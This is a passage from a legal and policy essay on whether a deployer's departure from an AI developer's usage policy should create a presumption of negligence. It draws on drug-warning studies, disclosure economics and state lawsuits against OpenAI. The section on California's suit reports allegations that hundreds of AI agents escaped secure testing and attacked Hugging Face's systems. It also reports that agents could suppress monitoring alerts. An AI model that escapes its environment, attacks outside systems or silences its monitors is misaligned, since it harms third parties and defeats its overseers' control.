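| Do not prescribe to a particular group | A fall in that group, and often in other groups too |
| Take care when using the drug | Anything from a large change to none |

Human review of AI output most resembles the first row, because someone has to repeat it for every patient and it usually finds nothing wrong. If clinics behave like doctors, a rule requiring a nurse to read every reply will be among the hardest to sustain, even though the required act is clearly defined. A deployer can also hardly weigh a precaution it doesn't know about, and Dusetzina found that doctors and patients were largely unaware of specific recommendations.

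British warnings appear to have had larger effects. Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing*, reanalysed earlier studies to estimate how much prescribing had changed, relative to its previous trend, a year after a warning. Prescribing fell by 34% on average when regulators restricted or changed a drug's approved uses, and by 11% when they only asked doctors to be aware of a risk. It fell by 47% after warnings sent by letter and by 13% after those in drug bulletins. Regulators probably save letters for more urgent problems, but prescribing still fell more after letters when the researchers compared only restrictions on use (42% against 17%). Most of the underlying studies had a high risk of bias, because doctors often heard about a drug's dangers from several sources at once.

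Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, tried to avoid some of these problems. They selected 24 advisories from Canada, Denmark, Britain and the United States by fixed criteria, rather than relying on warnings that other researchers had found interesting. They compared drug use after each advisory with use in a country that had not issued the same advisory, or in an earlier period. After the 20 advisories that did not concern doses, use of the drug fell by an average of only 5.8% (confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%).

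The same study found no significant difference between advisories with explicit prescribing advice and those without. This seems to contradict the British result, but the researchers counted a recommendation to consider a drug's risk as explicit advice, which is much vaguer than telling doctors not to prescribe it. They also added this comparison after planning the main study. The evidence still favours specific instructions, though less strongly than the British figures suggest.

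*Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes* (de Vries, Denig and colleagues, 2025), a newer review of European safety letters, examined 103 outcomes, such as doctors' knowledge or prescribing, and found a high impact on only 30. Letters about more serious dangers did no better than the others.

### Checks at the point of use

The electronic system that Lasser's doctors used could detect drug allergies and suggest doses, but it gave no alerts about boxed warnings. Her team urged the FDA to make the warnings more specific and to word them so that a computer could check them.

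There is reasonable evidence that prescribing alerts change what doctors do. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* counted thirteen randomised trials, eight of which reported better prescribing. Of the 56 studies that only tracked prescribing over time, 50 reported a benefit, but other changes may explain some of their results. There is less evidence that alerts improve patients' health, because ten of the thirteen trials did not report what happened to patients.

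A check that is hard to bypass can also do harm. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding. Doctors gave up the combination after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% of ordinary ones. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients.

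A clinic network could build the developer's review rule into its software in the same way, so that the software holds every medical reply until a nurse approves it. That would probably work better than a sentence in a usage policy, but it would need an exception for urgent messages that arrive when the nurse is busy.

Layout also affects whether people find an instruction. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the information patients receive with medicines. In one study of three leaflets that complied with EU rules, people found 75% of the topics they looked for and understood about 90% of those they found. A deployer who must piece together instructions from several documents is likely to have similar trouble finding them.

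Yang and colleagues describe a test of a label for naloxone, a treatment for opioid overdose. Of 710 people, 98.2% understood that they should give the first dose and 90.3% that they should call emergency services immediately, but only 81.1% got the whole sequence right. A developer could test in this way whether clinic managers understand its usage policy before anyone relied on it in court. No study in their review directly showed that better information for patients had reduced medication errors or injuries.

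### Too many warnings

Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) used software to count the adverse effects listed on more than 5,600 American drug labels. The average label listed about 70, and one listed 525. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient cannot discuss 70 effects, and a list that long gives little help in choosing which ones to mention.

The count does not prove that long labels make doctors less careful, because the researchers did not measure what doctors read or did. Research on electronic alerts provides more direct evidence of overload. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding them was often correct, because many were irrelevant to the patient, but doctors who routinely dismiss alerts may also dismiss one that could have prevented an injury.

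A clinic manager reading a long system card has the same problem, because few of its findings concern patients' messages. If a court expected deployers to have acted on every limitation in such a document, it would hold the manager to a higher standard than doctors meet with drug labels.

### Overreaction

People can also respond to a warning by giving up something useful. After Australian and British regulators warned that the diabetes drug pioglitazone might cause bladder cancer, its use fell substantially in both countries. But Mintzes, Roughead and colleagues found in *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories* that the fall was not concentrated among the higher-risk patients the advisories had identified. Doctors seem to have understood the general message that the drug was dangerous but missed the details about which patients were at risk.

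Use of varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, fell by 38% in Medicaid after FDA warnings about psychiatric side effects. Prescribing also declined at veterans' hospitals, and *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* suggests that this decline may have harmed public health. A large trial later found no significant increase in serious psychiatric effects, and the FDA removed the boxed warning in 2016. Some smokers presumably went without effective treatment in the meantime.

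Doctors may respond to a boxed warning even when the evidence behind it is weak. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* found that use of the drug declined after a boxed warning about psychiatric effects, although causal evidence for those effects was lacking. In a negligence case, such a decline would give a jury very little evidence of whether the warning was right.

The longest argument about overreaction to warnings concerns antidepressants. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that the drugs could increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. It had pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those taking an antidepressant had such thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo, and no patient in the trials died by suicide. In the warning, the FDA told doctors to watch young patients closely, but it did not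 forbid treatment.

Critics of the antidepressant warning believe it caused deaths by discouraging treatment. Gibbons and colleagues (2007) reported that prescriptions for young people fell about 22% in both the United States and the Netherlands. The youth suicide rate rose 14% in the United States between 2003 and 2004, and 49% in the Netherlands between 2003 and 2005. Lu and colleagues (2014), using data from eleven American health plans, found that antidepressant use among adolescents fell 31% below its expected level, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose 21.7%. Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reviewed what they considered the most rigorous studies and concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and increased suicides among young people.

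Defenders of the warning have good answers to parts of this. American prescriptions had barely fallen in 2004, the year suicides rose, so the warning is unlikely to explain that rise. Barber, Miller and Azrael (2014) objected that drug poisonings were a poor measure of suicide attempts, and that other national data showed no increase. Lu and colleagues themselves found no change in deaths by suicide. In Britain, where regulators advised against most of these drugs for under-18s in 2003, Wheeler and colleagues (2008) found that prescribing fell sharply without a rise in suicide or self-harm. The original evidence for the warning also came from randomised trials, whereas national suicide rates change for many reasons.

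Prescribing clearly fell, but the effect on suicide is not well established. Doctors also seem to have prescribed less without monitoring their patients more closely. This fits Dusetzina's finding that warnings about monitoring generally reduced a drug's use but increased monitoring only slightly and briefly. British doctors even prescribed less fluoxetine to young people, although regulators had exempted it from their advice.

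A clinic network that feared liability might react to a review rule in the same way, by closing its night service instead of paying a nurse to review answers. Some patients would receive no answer until morning. That could be better or worse than an unreviewed answer, depending on how often the model was wrong and what patients did when nobody replied.

### Whether legal pressure changes practice

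None of these studies tested what happens when ignoring a label makes a doctor more likely to lose in court. The best evidence that legal standards affect medical practice comes from a different change in malpractice law, in which many states stopped judging doctors by local customs and began judging them by national standards. Michael Frakes (2013), in the *American Economic Review*, used hospital records to test whether practice changed too.

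He compared how often hospitals in each state used certain treatments and procedures, including caesarean births, with the national average. After a state adopted a national standard, its gap from that average shrank by 30% to 50%. Rates tended to fall in states where they had been unusually high and rise where they had been unusually low. He used states that kept their existing rule as the comparison, which makes it harder to attribute the result to a general trend towards uniform medicine.

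The content of a legal standard can influence what doctors do. However, Frakes found no accompanying change in patients' health, and more uniform care is not necessarily better. Frakes and Jena (2016) later found that the quality of care did improve in states where it had been poor before the standard changed. The benefit of a new standard therefore depends largely on whether it is better than existing practice, and nobody has established that AI usage policies meet that condition.

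Doctors learn national practice from medical school, journals and colleagues, even if they never read a court decision, but they don't absorb the contents of a package insert in the same way. A presumption could give them a reason to read the insert, but only if they knew about the presumption, and few doctors follow state appeal court decisions on the law of evidence. The comparison with package inserts is also imperfect because AI deployers may be easier to reach than doctors. A hospital or bank has lawyers and insurers who would tell it about a new rule.

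No published study appears to compare doctors in the states that followed *Mulder* with doctors elsewhere, so nobody knows whether the rule made patients safer. New York might provide a test, because one of its appeal courts adopted the rule in 1984 and the state's highest court rejected it in 1999. Researchers could compare New York with neighbouring states to see whether its doctors' testing and dosing moved closer to package inserts between those dates and then moved away again. The effect might be too small to detect, since few patients sue and fewer still rely on an insert in their case.

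### Who reads AI documents

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured what share of deployers read an AI model's card or usage policy before using the model, or what share comply with it afterwards. The available research mostly covers what the documents contain and which models are popular.

*Learning From the Best* (2026) examined what distinguishes popular models on Hugging Face. The documentation features it identified as important included material that helps people understand a model, try it, trace related work and cite it. A keyword check found text about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. But the study's measures could not distinguish a card that explained a model's limits from one that was merely long, so they cannot show whether users cared about the warnings. Popular models may also have better cards because successful teams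 have more time to write them.

Many deployers would find few warnings in model cards even if they looked. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that 99% of the cards it inspected did not state out-of-scope uses and 96% had no section on bias, risks and limitations. Deployers may also have reason to distrust what they find, since Chae and colleagues cite research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claim and the results in independent deployments.

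Some researchers have started to ask users how they use AI test results. The interview guide for *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting such results, includes questions about what people are trying to decide when they look at them, how often they look, and what information is usually missing. The answers could help developers write better documents, but they would be weaker evidence of compliance, because people who agree to an interview about evaluation are probably more interested in it than a typical clinic manager is.

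Older research on software contracts suggests that few people will read terms carefully. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. A business buying a medical messaging system should be more careful than someone buying home software, but the person who reads the contract may be a lawyer who never speaks to whoever sets the night rota.

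Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well people review AI-written drafts by asking twenty primary care doctors to use them to answer simulated patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. More than a third of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, and only one doctor corrected all four errors. All twenty doctors would still have formally complied with a rule requiring a qualified person to review each reply. The study was small and used simulated messages, but the task was almost the same as the one the clinic network had given its nurse.

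## What developers would disclose under such a rule

Researchers who study drug labels can treat the wording as fixed and ask what doctors did with it, but an AI developer can rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes. It would have good reason to do so once a court gave the policy legal force, because each added precaution could shift part of a future loss onto a customer. The documents that courts relied on under the proposal would therefore differ from the ones developers publish now, and they might not be better.

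### Four ways to write the documents

The presumption applies to deployers, so it benefits a developer only indirectly, by shifting more of the fault onto its customers. A developer benefits most from a written precaution that customers are likely to skip and that addresses the harm likely to result.

Suppose a developer tests its model on messages about bleeding, finds that it misses one case in twenty, and publishes that figure with an instruction to pass all such messages to a nurse. Careful customers may value the figure, and the test is evidence that the developer itself took care. But the legal benefit comes almost entirely from the instruction, because a clinic cannot breach an error rate. The developer could get the same presumption by publishing the instruction without running the test. A court could prevent this by giving weight only to precautions that the developer had evidence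 for, but Minnesota's 1970 rule had no such condition.

A developer could also list every limit it can think of. Adding a line to a usage policy takes a lawyer a few minutes and gives each customer one more thing to overlook. The requirement that the harm match the precaution offers little protection, since a long enough list will include a precaution that matches almost any harm. Deployers would struggle to pick out the important items, as a doctor might on a label with seventy side effects, yet the presumption would apply whether or not they had read the list. A network could still explain that nobody in the trade follows a particular item, and a jury might well accept that, but only after the network had paid for a trial.

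A developer might go further and disclaim a profitable use while still selling the model for it, for example by stating that the model is not for answering questions about symptoms but selling it to clinics for that purpose. Every such clinic would depart from the documents as soon as it used the model this way. It would then have to justify the whole service, whereas the network that dropped its night nurse had to justify only her absence.

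If the developer instead asks only for "appropriate human oversight", no customer can clearly depart from its documents, and the presumption will rarely apply. The developer loses some help in court but doesn't frighten customers away. Its main risk is a claim for failure to warn, in which an injured person argues that a manufacturer knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users about it. Developers with little to fear from such claims therefore risk the least by being vague.

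### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer sells a model to 100 clinic networks, which use it to answer patients' messages. Each network pays $30,000 a year. The developer expects to pay an average of $8,000 a year per network in damages and legal fees, with no incidents in most years and some in a few. Ignoring its other costs, it nets $22,000 a year from each network, or $2.2 million in all.

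The developer then adds a sentence to its documents stating that the model is not for messages about symptoms. It changes nothing else, and its sales staff keep visiting clinics. Courts now presume that a network using the model for such messages is negligent, so the developer's expected liability falls to $2,000 a network. Ten networks notice the exclusion and move to a competitor. The developer nets $28,000 from each of the other 90, or $2.52 million. It comes out ahead by excluding the use unless more than about 21% of customers leave.

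The remaining networks' patients are no safer, because those networks use the model as before. The developer has moved $6,000 of expected loss onto each network. If the networks understand this from the documents, they will want $6,000 off the price. The developer would then net $22,000 from each of 90 networks, or $1.98 million, which is less than it made before the exclusion.

Only some networks will read the documents. If the developer can bargain with each one separately, the exclusion is profitable as long as no more than 53 of the 90, or about 59%, ask for the discount. The research on software licences gives little reason to expect that many to read the documents. Large hospital groups have lawyers who might spot the exclusion, but small networks often don't. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, an economic analysis of how companies reveal safety, similarly finds that when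 a small share of buyers assume every product is safe, profits rise on both safer and less safe products, and companies have less reason to disclose voluntarily.

Even if the networks read the exclusion, it could still be profitable for the developer if they could not pay damages. A network with few assets and little insurance might expect to pay only a third of what it would owe. The exclusion would then cost it $2,000, so it would ask for only that much off the price. The developer would net $26,000 from each of 90 networks, or $2.34 million, and the exclusion would again be profitable. Injured patients would bear the other $4,000, because they would win judgments they could not collect. In a state that lets a patient collect her whole award from any defendant at fault, she could turn to the developer, whose own liability would then stay above $2,000.

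Honest testing can also be profitable. Suppose the developer finds out which messages its model gets wrong and instructs networks to send those to a nurse. Following the instruction costs each network $1,000 a year, so each pays the developer that much less. Fewer patients come to harm, and the developer's expected liability halves to $4,000 a network. With all 100 networks, the developer nets $2.5 million before paying for the tests, so testing is more profitable than doing nothing if it costs less than $300,000 a year.

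| Developer's choice | Networks | Price | Developer's expected liability per network | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the documents vague | 100 | $30,000 | $8,000 | $2.20 million |
| Exclude the use; the remaining networks do not read | 90 | $30,000 | $2,000 | $2.52 million |
| Exclude the use; the remaining networks read and can pay damages | 90 | $24,000 | $2,000 | $1.98 million |
| Exclude the use; the remaining networks read but can pay only a third | 90 | $28,000 | $2,000 | $2.34 million |
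| Test, and publish a precaution that networks follow | 100 | $29,000 | $4,000 | $2.50 million, less the cost of testing |

The developer's best choice depends on whether deployers read the documentation. If they do, and can pay, testing is the only option in the table that can leave the developer better off than vague documentation, because it reduces the total loss. If they don't, the paper exclusion nets the developer more than testing would, even if the tests were free, because deployers who don't read the new precaution won't follow it, so the tests would prevent few injuries.

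### Whether to find out at all

The example assumes that a developer will learn its model's risks if the tests are worth their price. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes that decision with an economic model. In it, a company does not know how much harm its product does, but can find out at a cost that varies from company to company. Buyers know only how harmful such products are on average. The paper compares a law that makes companies publish whatever they learn with one that lets them keep quiet.

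A second example, also with invented figures, shows how the mechanism works. Each of 100 developers has an even chance of having a model that causes a customer $2,000 or $10,000 of harm, an average of $6,000. Customers subtract the harm they expect from the price they will pay. Half of the developers test their models. If they must publish the results, a developer that tests loses either $2,000 or $10,000 from its price, or $6,000 on average. A developer that doesn't test also loses $6,000, so developers gain nothing on average by testing.

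If developers may instead stay silent, the 25 with good results publish them and the 25 with bad results do not. Customers cannot tell those 25 apart from the 50 that never tested. The average harm across these 75 silent developers is about $7,333, so customers pay a silent developer that much less. A developer that tests therefore loses $2,000 if the results are good and $7,333 if they are bad, or $4,667 on average, which is $2,667 less than it would lose by not testing.

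In the full model, testing has some value to a company even when disclosure is compulsory, because the company can adjust its price to what it learns. Testing is always worth more when the company can hide a bad result. More companies therefore test under voluntary disclosure, and the public learns of more good results, but compulsory disclosure also reveals the bad results of the companies that do test. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either law can leave society better off, but found no simple condition for telling which.

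A company can hide a bad test result only because some companies that publish nothing have no result to publish. If customers knew that every developer had tested, the safest of the silent ones would gain by publishing, then the next safest, until customers took silence as a sign of a bad result. Leading AI developers are known for extensive testing, so customers should be suspicious if one of them publishes nothing about a common use such as answering medical questions. Silence about an unusual use is much harder to interpret because the developer may not have tested it.

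Polinsky and Shavell reached the same result for companies that are liable for negligence. In their model, courts set the standard perfectly, so every company meets it and none pays damages. Real developers cannot count on that. The model also deals with how carefully a company makes its product, whereas AI documents are most likely to provoke claims about whether the company gave adequate warning.

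Their discussion of strict liability fits the AI proposal better. If a company pays for all the harm its product causes, buyers need not worry about the risk, and a disclosure requirement makes no difference. But buyers can often prevent harm by taking precautions, and full compensation leaves them too little reason to do so. The usual remedy is a defence that denies compensation to careless users. Once courts allow that defence, the company wants customers to know even its worst results. It pays for the injuries and, through lower demand, for the precautions, so it wants customers to take exactly the precautions that are worth their cost.

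A presumption against deployers who drop a precaution has a similar purpose. But in the model, the defence encourages candour because the company pays for all the other injuries. A developer that seldom pays for any injury has much less reason to publish its worst results. The proposal would therefore probably produce better documents if developers also faced substantial liability than if they had the kind of immunity the RISE Act offers.

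In the theoretical model, the buyer is also the person who gets hurt. When a clinic network buys an AI model, however, its patients suffer the injuries, so the network will care about the risk mainly to the extent that it expects to pay damages. A presumption of negligence would raise the damages it expects to pay and give it a stronger reason to ask the developer for test results. This is an advantage of the proposal, provided the network has the money to pay.

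### Test results as evidence for plaintiffs

Testing carries a legal risk that Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that a developer can use its testing records to prove that it took care, but a plaintiff can use them to prove that the model can cause the harm in question and that the developer knew it, which may lead to punitive damages. A purely self-interested company may therefore prefer not to investigate a worrying result.

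Manufacturers of drugs and cars face the same temptation, but regulators can make them test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because developers face no comparable regulator. It also matters more, since the public depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

He doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Juries would still award more against a company that had known of a danger, and evidence that a model caused the harm would be even more costly to the company, because the plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness. For example, if a developer lets anyone download its model and a criminal uses a copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model was used. The developer might have logs if it ran the model on its own servers instead. The riskier kind of release therefore leaves less evidence, though under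 negligence a court can at least count the decision to release the model that way against the developer.

The AI proposal would only partly offset these incentives. Suppose a developer discovers that its model misses internal bleeding and publishes a precaution. The developer can then blame any network that drops the precaution. But if a network follows it and a patient is still harmed, the patient can use the discovery as evidence against the developer.

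There is some evidence that testing is worth the legal risk. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI said that GPT-4o, the model involved, had passed its safety testing, and cited a scorecard that the company publishes. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. A developer with no tests to cite would have had more trouble answering that allegation. Anthropic also publishes many unflattering results in its system cards, well beyond what American law requires, so fear of lawsuits evidently does not stop every developer from disclosing such results. That fear may still influence which tests a developer runs, and outsiders have no good way to find out.

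The incentives change again when the harm is too large for the developer to pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than a trillion dollars in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer choice might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care, which gives it some reason to be careful. A presumption against deployers would help the victims of such a disaster little, because no clinic or bank could pay for the damage either.

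### Safety statements in the states' lawsuits

Several American states have begun to use OpenAI's own safety statements against it, though so far only in allegations. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), dated 1 June, quotes OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission". It contrasts this with the harm that ChatGPT has allegedly done, and with advertisements that promote ChatGPT for tasks such as running a 2,000-acre farm and managing people's health. Florida alleges that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. ChatGPT's own screen displays a notice that it can make mistakes, so a court may have to decide whether that notice makes up for the lack of one in the advertisements.

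According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, four of the ten counts in Florida's lawsuit concern deceptive and unfair trade practices, one concerns fraudulent misrepresentation, and only two concern negligence. Florida also cites OpenAI's published model specifications as one reason its courts have authority over the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that allegedly publishes them. A document that explains how a model should behave can therefore help a state bring another defendant into court.

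Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states allege that several measures, including the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, made it look safer than it was. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

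The suit that California filed on 16 November centres on that incident. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments and monitored them closely. The state alleges that hundreds of agents nevertheless got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. A similar argument helped to convict the Massachusetts trucking company whose truck had no working alarm.

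Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports another allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. California also relies on OpenAI's own publications. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and November research in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had responded by publishing detailed technical and independent reports.

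The state's use of the October and November reports supports Ramakrishnan's argument, because OpenAI published unwelcome findings and the state then cited them in a lawsuit against it. The gap between 27 and 80 incidents is evidence against the argument, because there the state objects that OpenAI disclosed too little. A cautious developer might respond to both with fewer reassurances and more warnings. That would make its documents less misleading, but it could also produce the long list of limits that customers cannot realistically follow. Under the proposed presumption, those limits would count against the customers.

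### Promotion that undoes a warning

Excluding a use in its documentation would be riskier for a developer if courts also considered how it sold the model. The best precedent concerns chloromycetin, the drug that killed Helen Mulder. Phyllis Stevens, a Californian with a chronic lung condition, received it six times after an operation in September 1964 and died in December 1965. Her family sued Parke Davis and her surgeon, A. J. Beland.

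In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co* (1973), Justice Sullivan of the Supreme Court of California compared the company's printed warnings with its sales campaign. Its salesmen urged doctors in person to use the drug and gave no spoken warning, although the brochures they left behind apparently contained written ones. The company gave away calendars and rulers bearing the drug's name and bought full-page advertisements that did not mention side effects. The drug's entry in the 1962 *Physicians' Desk Reference* had no warning either. Sullivan added that many doctors would never see the package insert, because it went to the pharmacist with the drug. Similarly, a system card may reach the company that builds a clinic's messaging software without reaching the clinic.

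Sullivan held that overpromotion can erode or even nullify an adequate warning. Parke Davis pointed out that Beland had testified he knew the danger. Sullivan answered that the jury could disbelieve the doctor, and that even if it believed him, it could find that his careless prescribing was a foreseeable consequence of the company's campaign and "indeed, the desired result". A doctor's knowledge of the warning had cleared Parke Davis in Minnesota, but in California both the doctor and the company remained liable. The court restored the jury's $400,000 verdict, which the trial judge had tried to reduce to about $65,000.

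A similar ruling would make the exclusion in the invented example worthless. If a court disregarded it because the sales staff had kept visiting clinics, the developer's expected liability would stay at $8,000 for each of the 90 remaining networks. The developer would net $1.98 million even if none of those networks had read the documents. A developer unsure how courts would rule would expect to profit from the exclusion only if it put the chance of enforcement above 41%.

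Overpromotion can be hard to prove. The Stevens family had letters from management to the salesmen, years of advertising, and a physician's testimony that the promotion had led doctors to prescribe the drug when they should not have. An AI developer might publish an admiring story about a hospital customer, or a high score on medical questions, without recommending that clinics use its model unsupervised. The FDA can act against a drug company's off-label promotion before anyone is hurt, but a court following *Stevens* has to wait for an injury. The ruling also left Beland liable. A clinic network that had believed a salesman would still face the presumption, although the salesman's promises would be a useful part of its explanation.

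### Updates, penalties and auditors

A duty to update a document can prevent a developer from leaving out a known danger. Drug companies already have such a duty, and Colorado's new act and the RISE bill include versions of it for AI developers. These duties depend largely on what the developer has learned, so a developer that never tests its model on messages about bleeding may never have anything to add. A duty to update without a duty to test could discourage testing, for the same reason that compulsory disclosure does in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

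California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A false claim about how well a model answers ordinary medical questions would usually fall outside that prohibition. The state's Unfair Competition Law is broader, and California is using it to seek $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe roughly $132,500, a small sum for OpenAI. The penalty could be much larger if the court counted each misled user instead. California also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

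Even a large penalty for falsehood would not prevent developers from writing exclusions that exist only on paper. "Do not use this model to answer questions about symptoms" is an instruction, so it cannot be false the way a test result can. To penalize the developer for such an exclusion, a state would have to show that the developer's advertising misled people about what it was selling.

Ramakrishnan suggests penalizing developers who fail to look for harms. A developer that lost a negligence case would owe damages beyond compensation if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. It could also owe extra damages if it had not employed competent, independent investigators, and after a catastrophe its directors could be personally liable for that omission. But these penalties would apply only after somebody had won a lawsuit, and Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough.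 He now thinks the law must require developers to investigate their models' risks in advance, and must give independent experts or officials the power to check. In 2024 he had written that detailed regulation of this kind might be premature.

Six AI companies agreed in late 2026 to hire outside auditors. An auditor could approve a company's controls without checking whether its usage policy is accurate or complete.

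Polinsky and Shavell identify a more basic limit. An independent body can vouch for a good test result, which makes it easier for buyers to believe. But they assume it cannot certify that a company has no bad results, because a private auditor has no power to find out everything the company knows. A government can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, but even these powers may not be enough if California's allegations against OpenAI are true. The journalist Suzanne Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

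Auditors may also be reluctant to offend the companies they examine. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the organisations that now test AI models, and that some of these founders probably still own shares in their old employers. The organisations also rely on the developers' permission to study the models. An auditor working under contract might have better access, but the developer would pay its fees.

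For the proposed presumption, one of the most useful checks an auditor could make is to compare the uses a developer's documents exclude with its sales records. A patient's lawyers might need a court order to see those records, but an auditor could ask for them before anyone was hurt. If the developer had excluded medical questions but was selling to 90 clinic networks, the auditor could notice the conflict without any expertise in AI.

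## Three versions of the rule tested on five deployments

An auditor who compared a developer's exclusions with its sales records might prevent some harmful deployments. After an injury, a court has to decide how much a departure from the documents should count against the deployer. There are three main options:

- **Evidence rule.** The jury may weigh the departure with everything else when it decides whether the deployer was careless. The departure alone does not get the injured person to a jury.
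- **Presumption.** If the departure meets certain conditions, the jury must find a breach unless the deployer produces evidence that it took reasonable care.
- **Automatic breach.** An unexcused departure is a breach, however careful the deployer was in other ways.

Under all three, the injured person still has to prove causation and damage.

Automatic breach would extend negligence per se to a private company's text. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law, allows five excuses for violating a safety statute:

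- The violation was reasonable given the person's childhood or physical incapacity.
- The person took reasonable care in trying to comply.
- The person had no reason to know the facts that made the statute apply.
- The public version of the requirement was confusing.
- Compliance would have been more dangerous than the violation.

The last excuse would protect a clinic that sent an urgent warning before its nurse could review it. But none of the excuses covers a deployer that replaced the required precaution with an equally effective one.

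### A draft of the presumption

The presumption could read as follows:

> A court must presume that a deployer failed to take reasonable care if the injured person proves that (1) the deployer departed from a specific limit on the model's use, or a specific required precaution, in the developer's documents; (2) that text was in force at the time and had reached the deployer early enough to act on; and (3) the harm came from the risk that the limit or precaution addressed. The presumption does not arise if the deployer shows that the developer marketed the excluded use, or marketed the model for use without the precaution. The deployer rebuts the presumption by producing evidence from which a reasonable jury could find that the deployer's own testing or safeguards dealt adequately with the risk. The burden of persuasion stays with the injured person. A departure that does not meet these conditions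 remains evidence that the jury may consider.

The word "specific" serves the same purpose as Minnesota's later requirement that recommendations be "clear and explicit". It excludes phrases such as "appropriate human oversight", and it prevents the presumption from arising for a use the documents never mention.

A document can reach a deployer even if nobody there reads it, because otherwise a business could escape the presumption by not reading what it receives. A usage policy that forms part of the contract would clearly qualify, but a warning on a web page that nobody sent to the deployer might not.

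Federal agencies would have trouble denying that they knew about the documents. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires an agency seeking bids for a language model to ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, its model or system cards, and resources such as user guides. The memo is mainly about political neutrality and truthfulness, but the same documents would show what the agency knew about a model's limits. OMB also warns that agencies buying through a reseller may get less information. A clinic that buys messaging software built on another company's model has the same problem, and its patient would have to prove that the clinic received the review rule.

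The deployer has to prove what the sales staff promised because, unlike the injured person, it was present at the sale. This requirement would make the paper exclusion much less profitable in the hypothetical example of 100 clinic networks.

The burden of persuasion stays with the injured person because the main reason for a presumption is that the deployer has the records, and requiring the deployer to produce them solves that problem. If the burden of persuasion also shifted, the closest cases would be decided by a text that no regulator has approved. Someone who expects deployers to meet the requirement with only a few test results might still prefer to shift the burden.

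### Evidence that could rebut it

Hospitals already have guidance on the kind of testing that could rebut the presumption. The Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes industry, recommend that hospitals validate a model on their own patients' data and workflows before using it, and monitor it afterwards. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen expect the recommendations to affect what courts consider reasonable care, even though the Joint Commission had not made them a condition of accreditation (*New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). Hospitals should also ask vendors how they validated a product and checked it for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*.

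The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, it covers a hospital's governance, monitoring and training but does not certify individual AI products. A certificate would help show that a hospital had a sensible process but could not show that a particular model was safe for a particular task.

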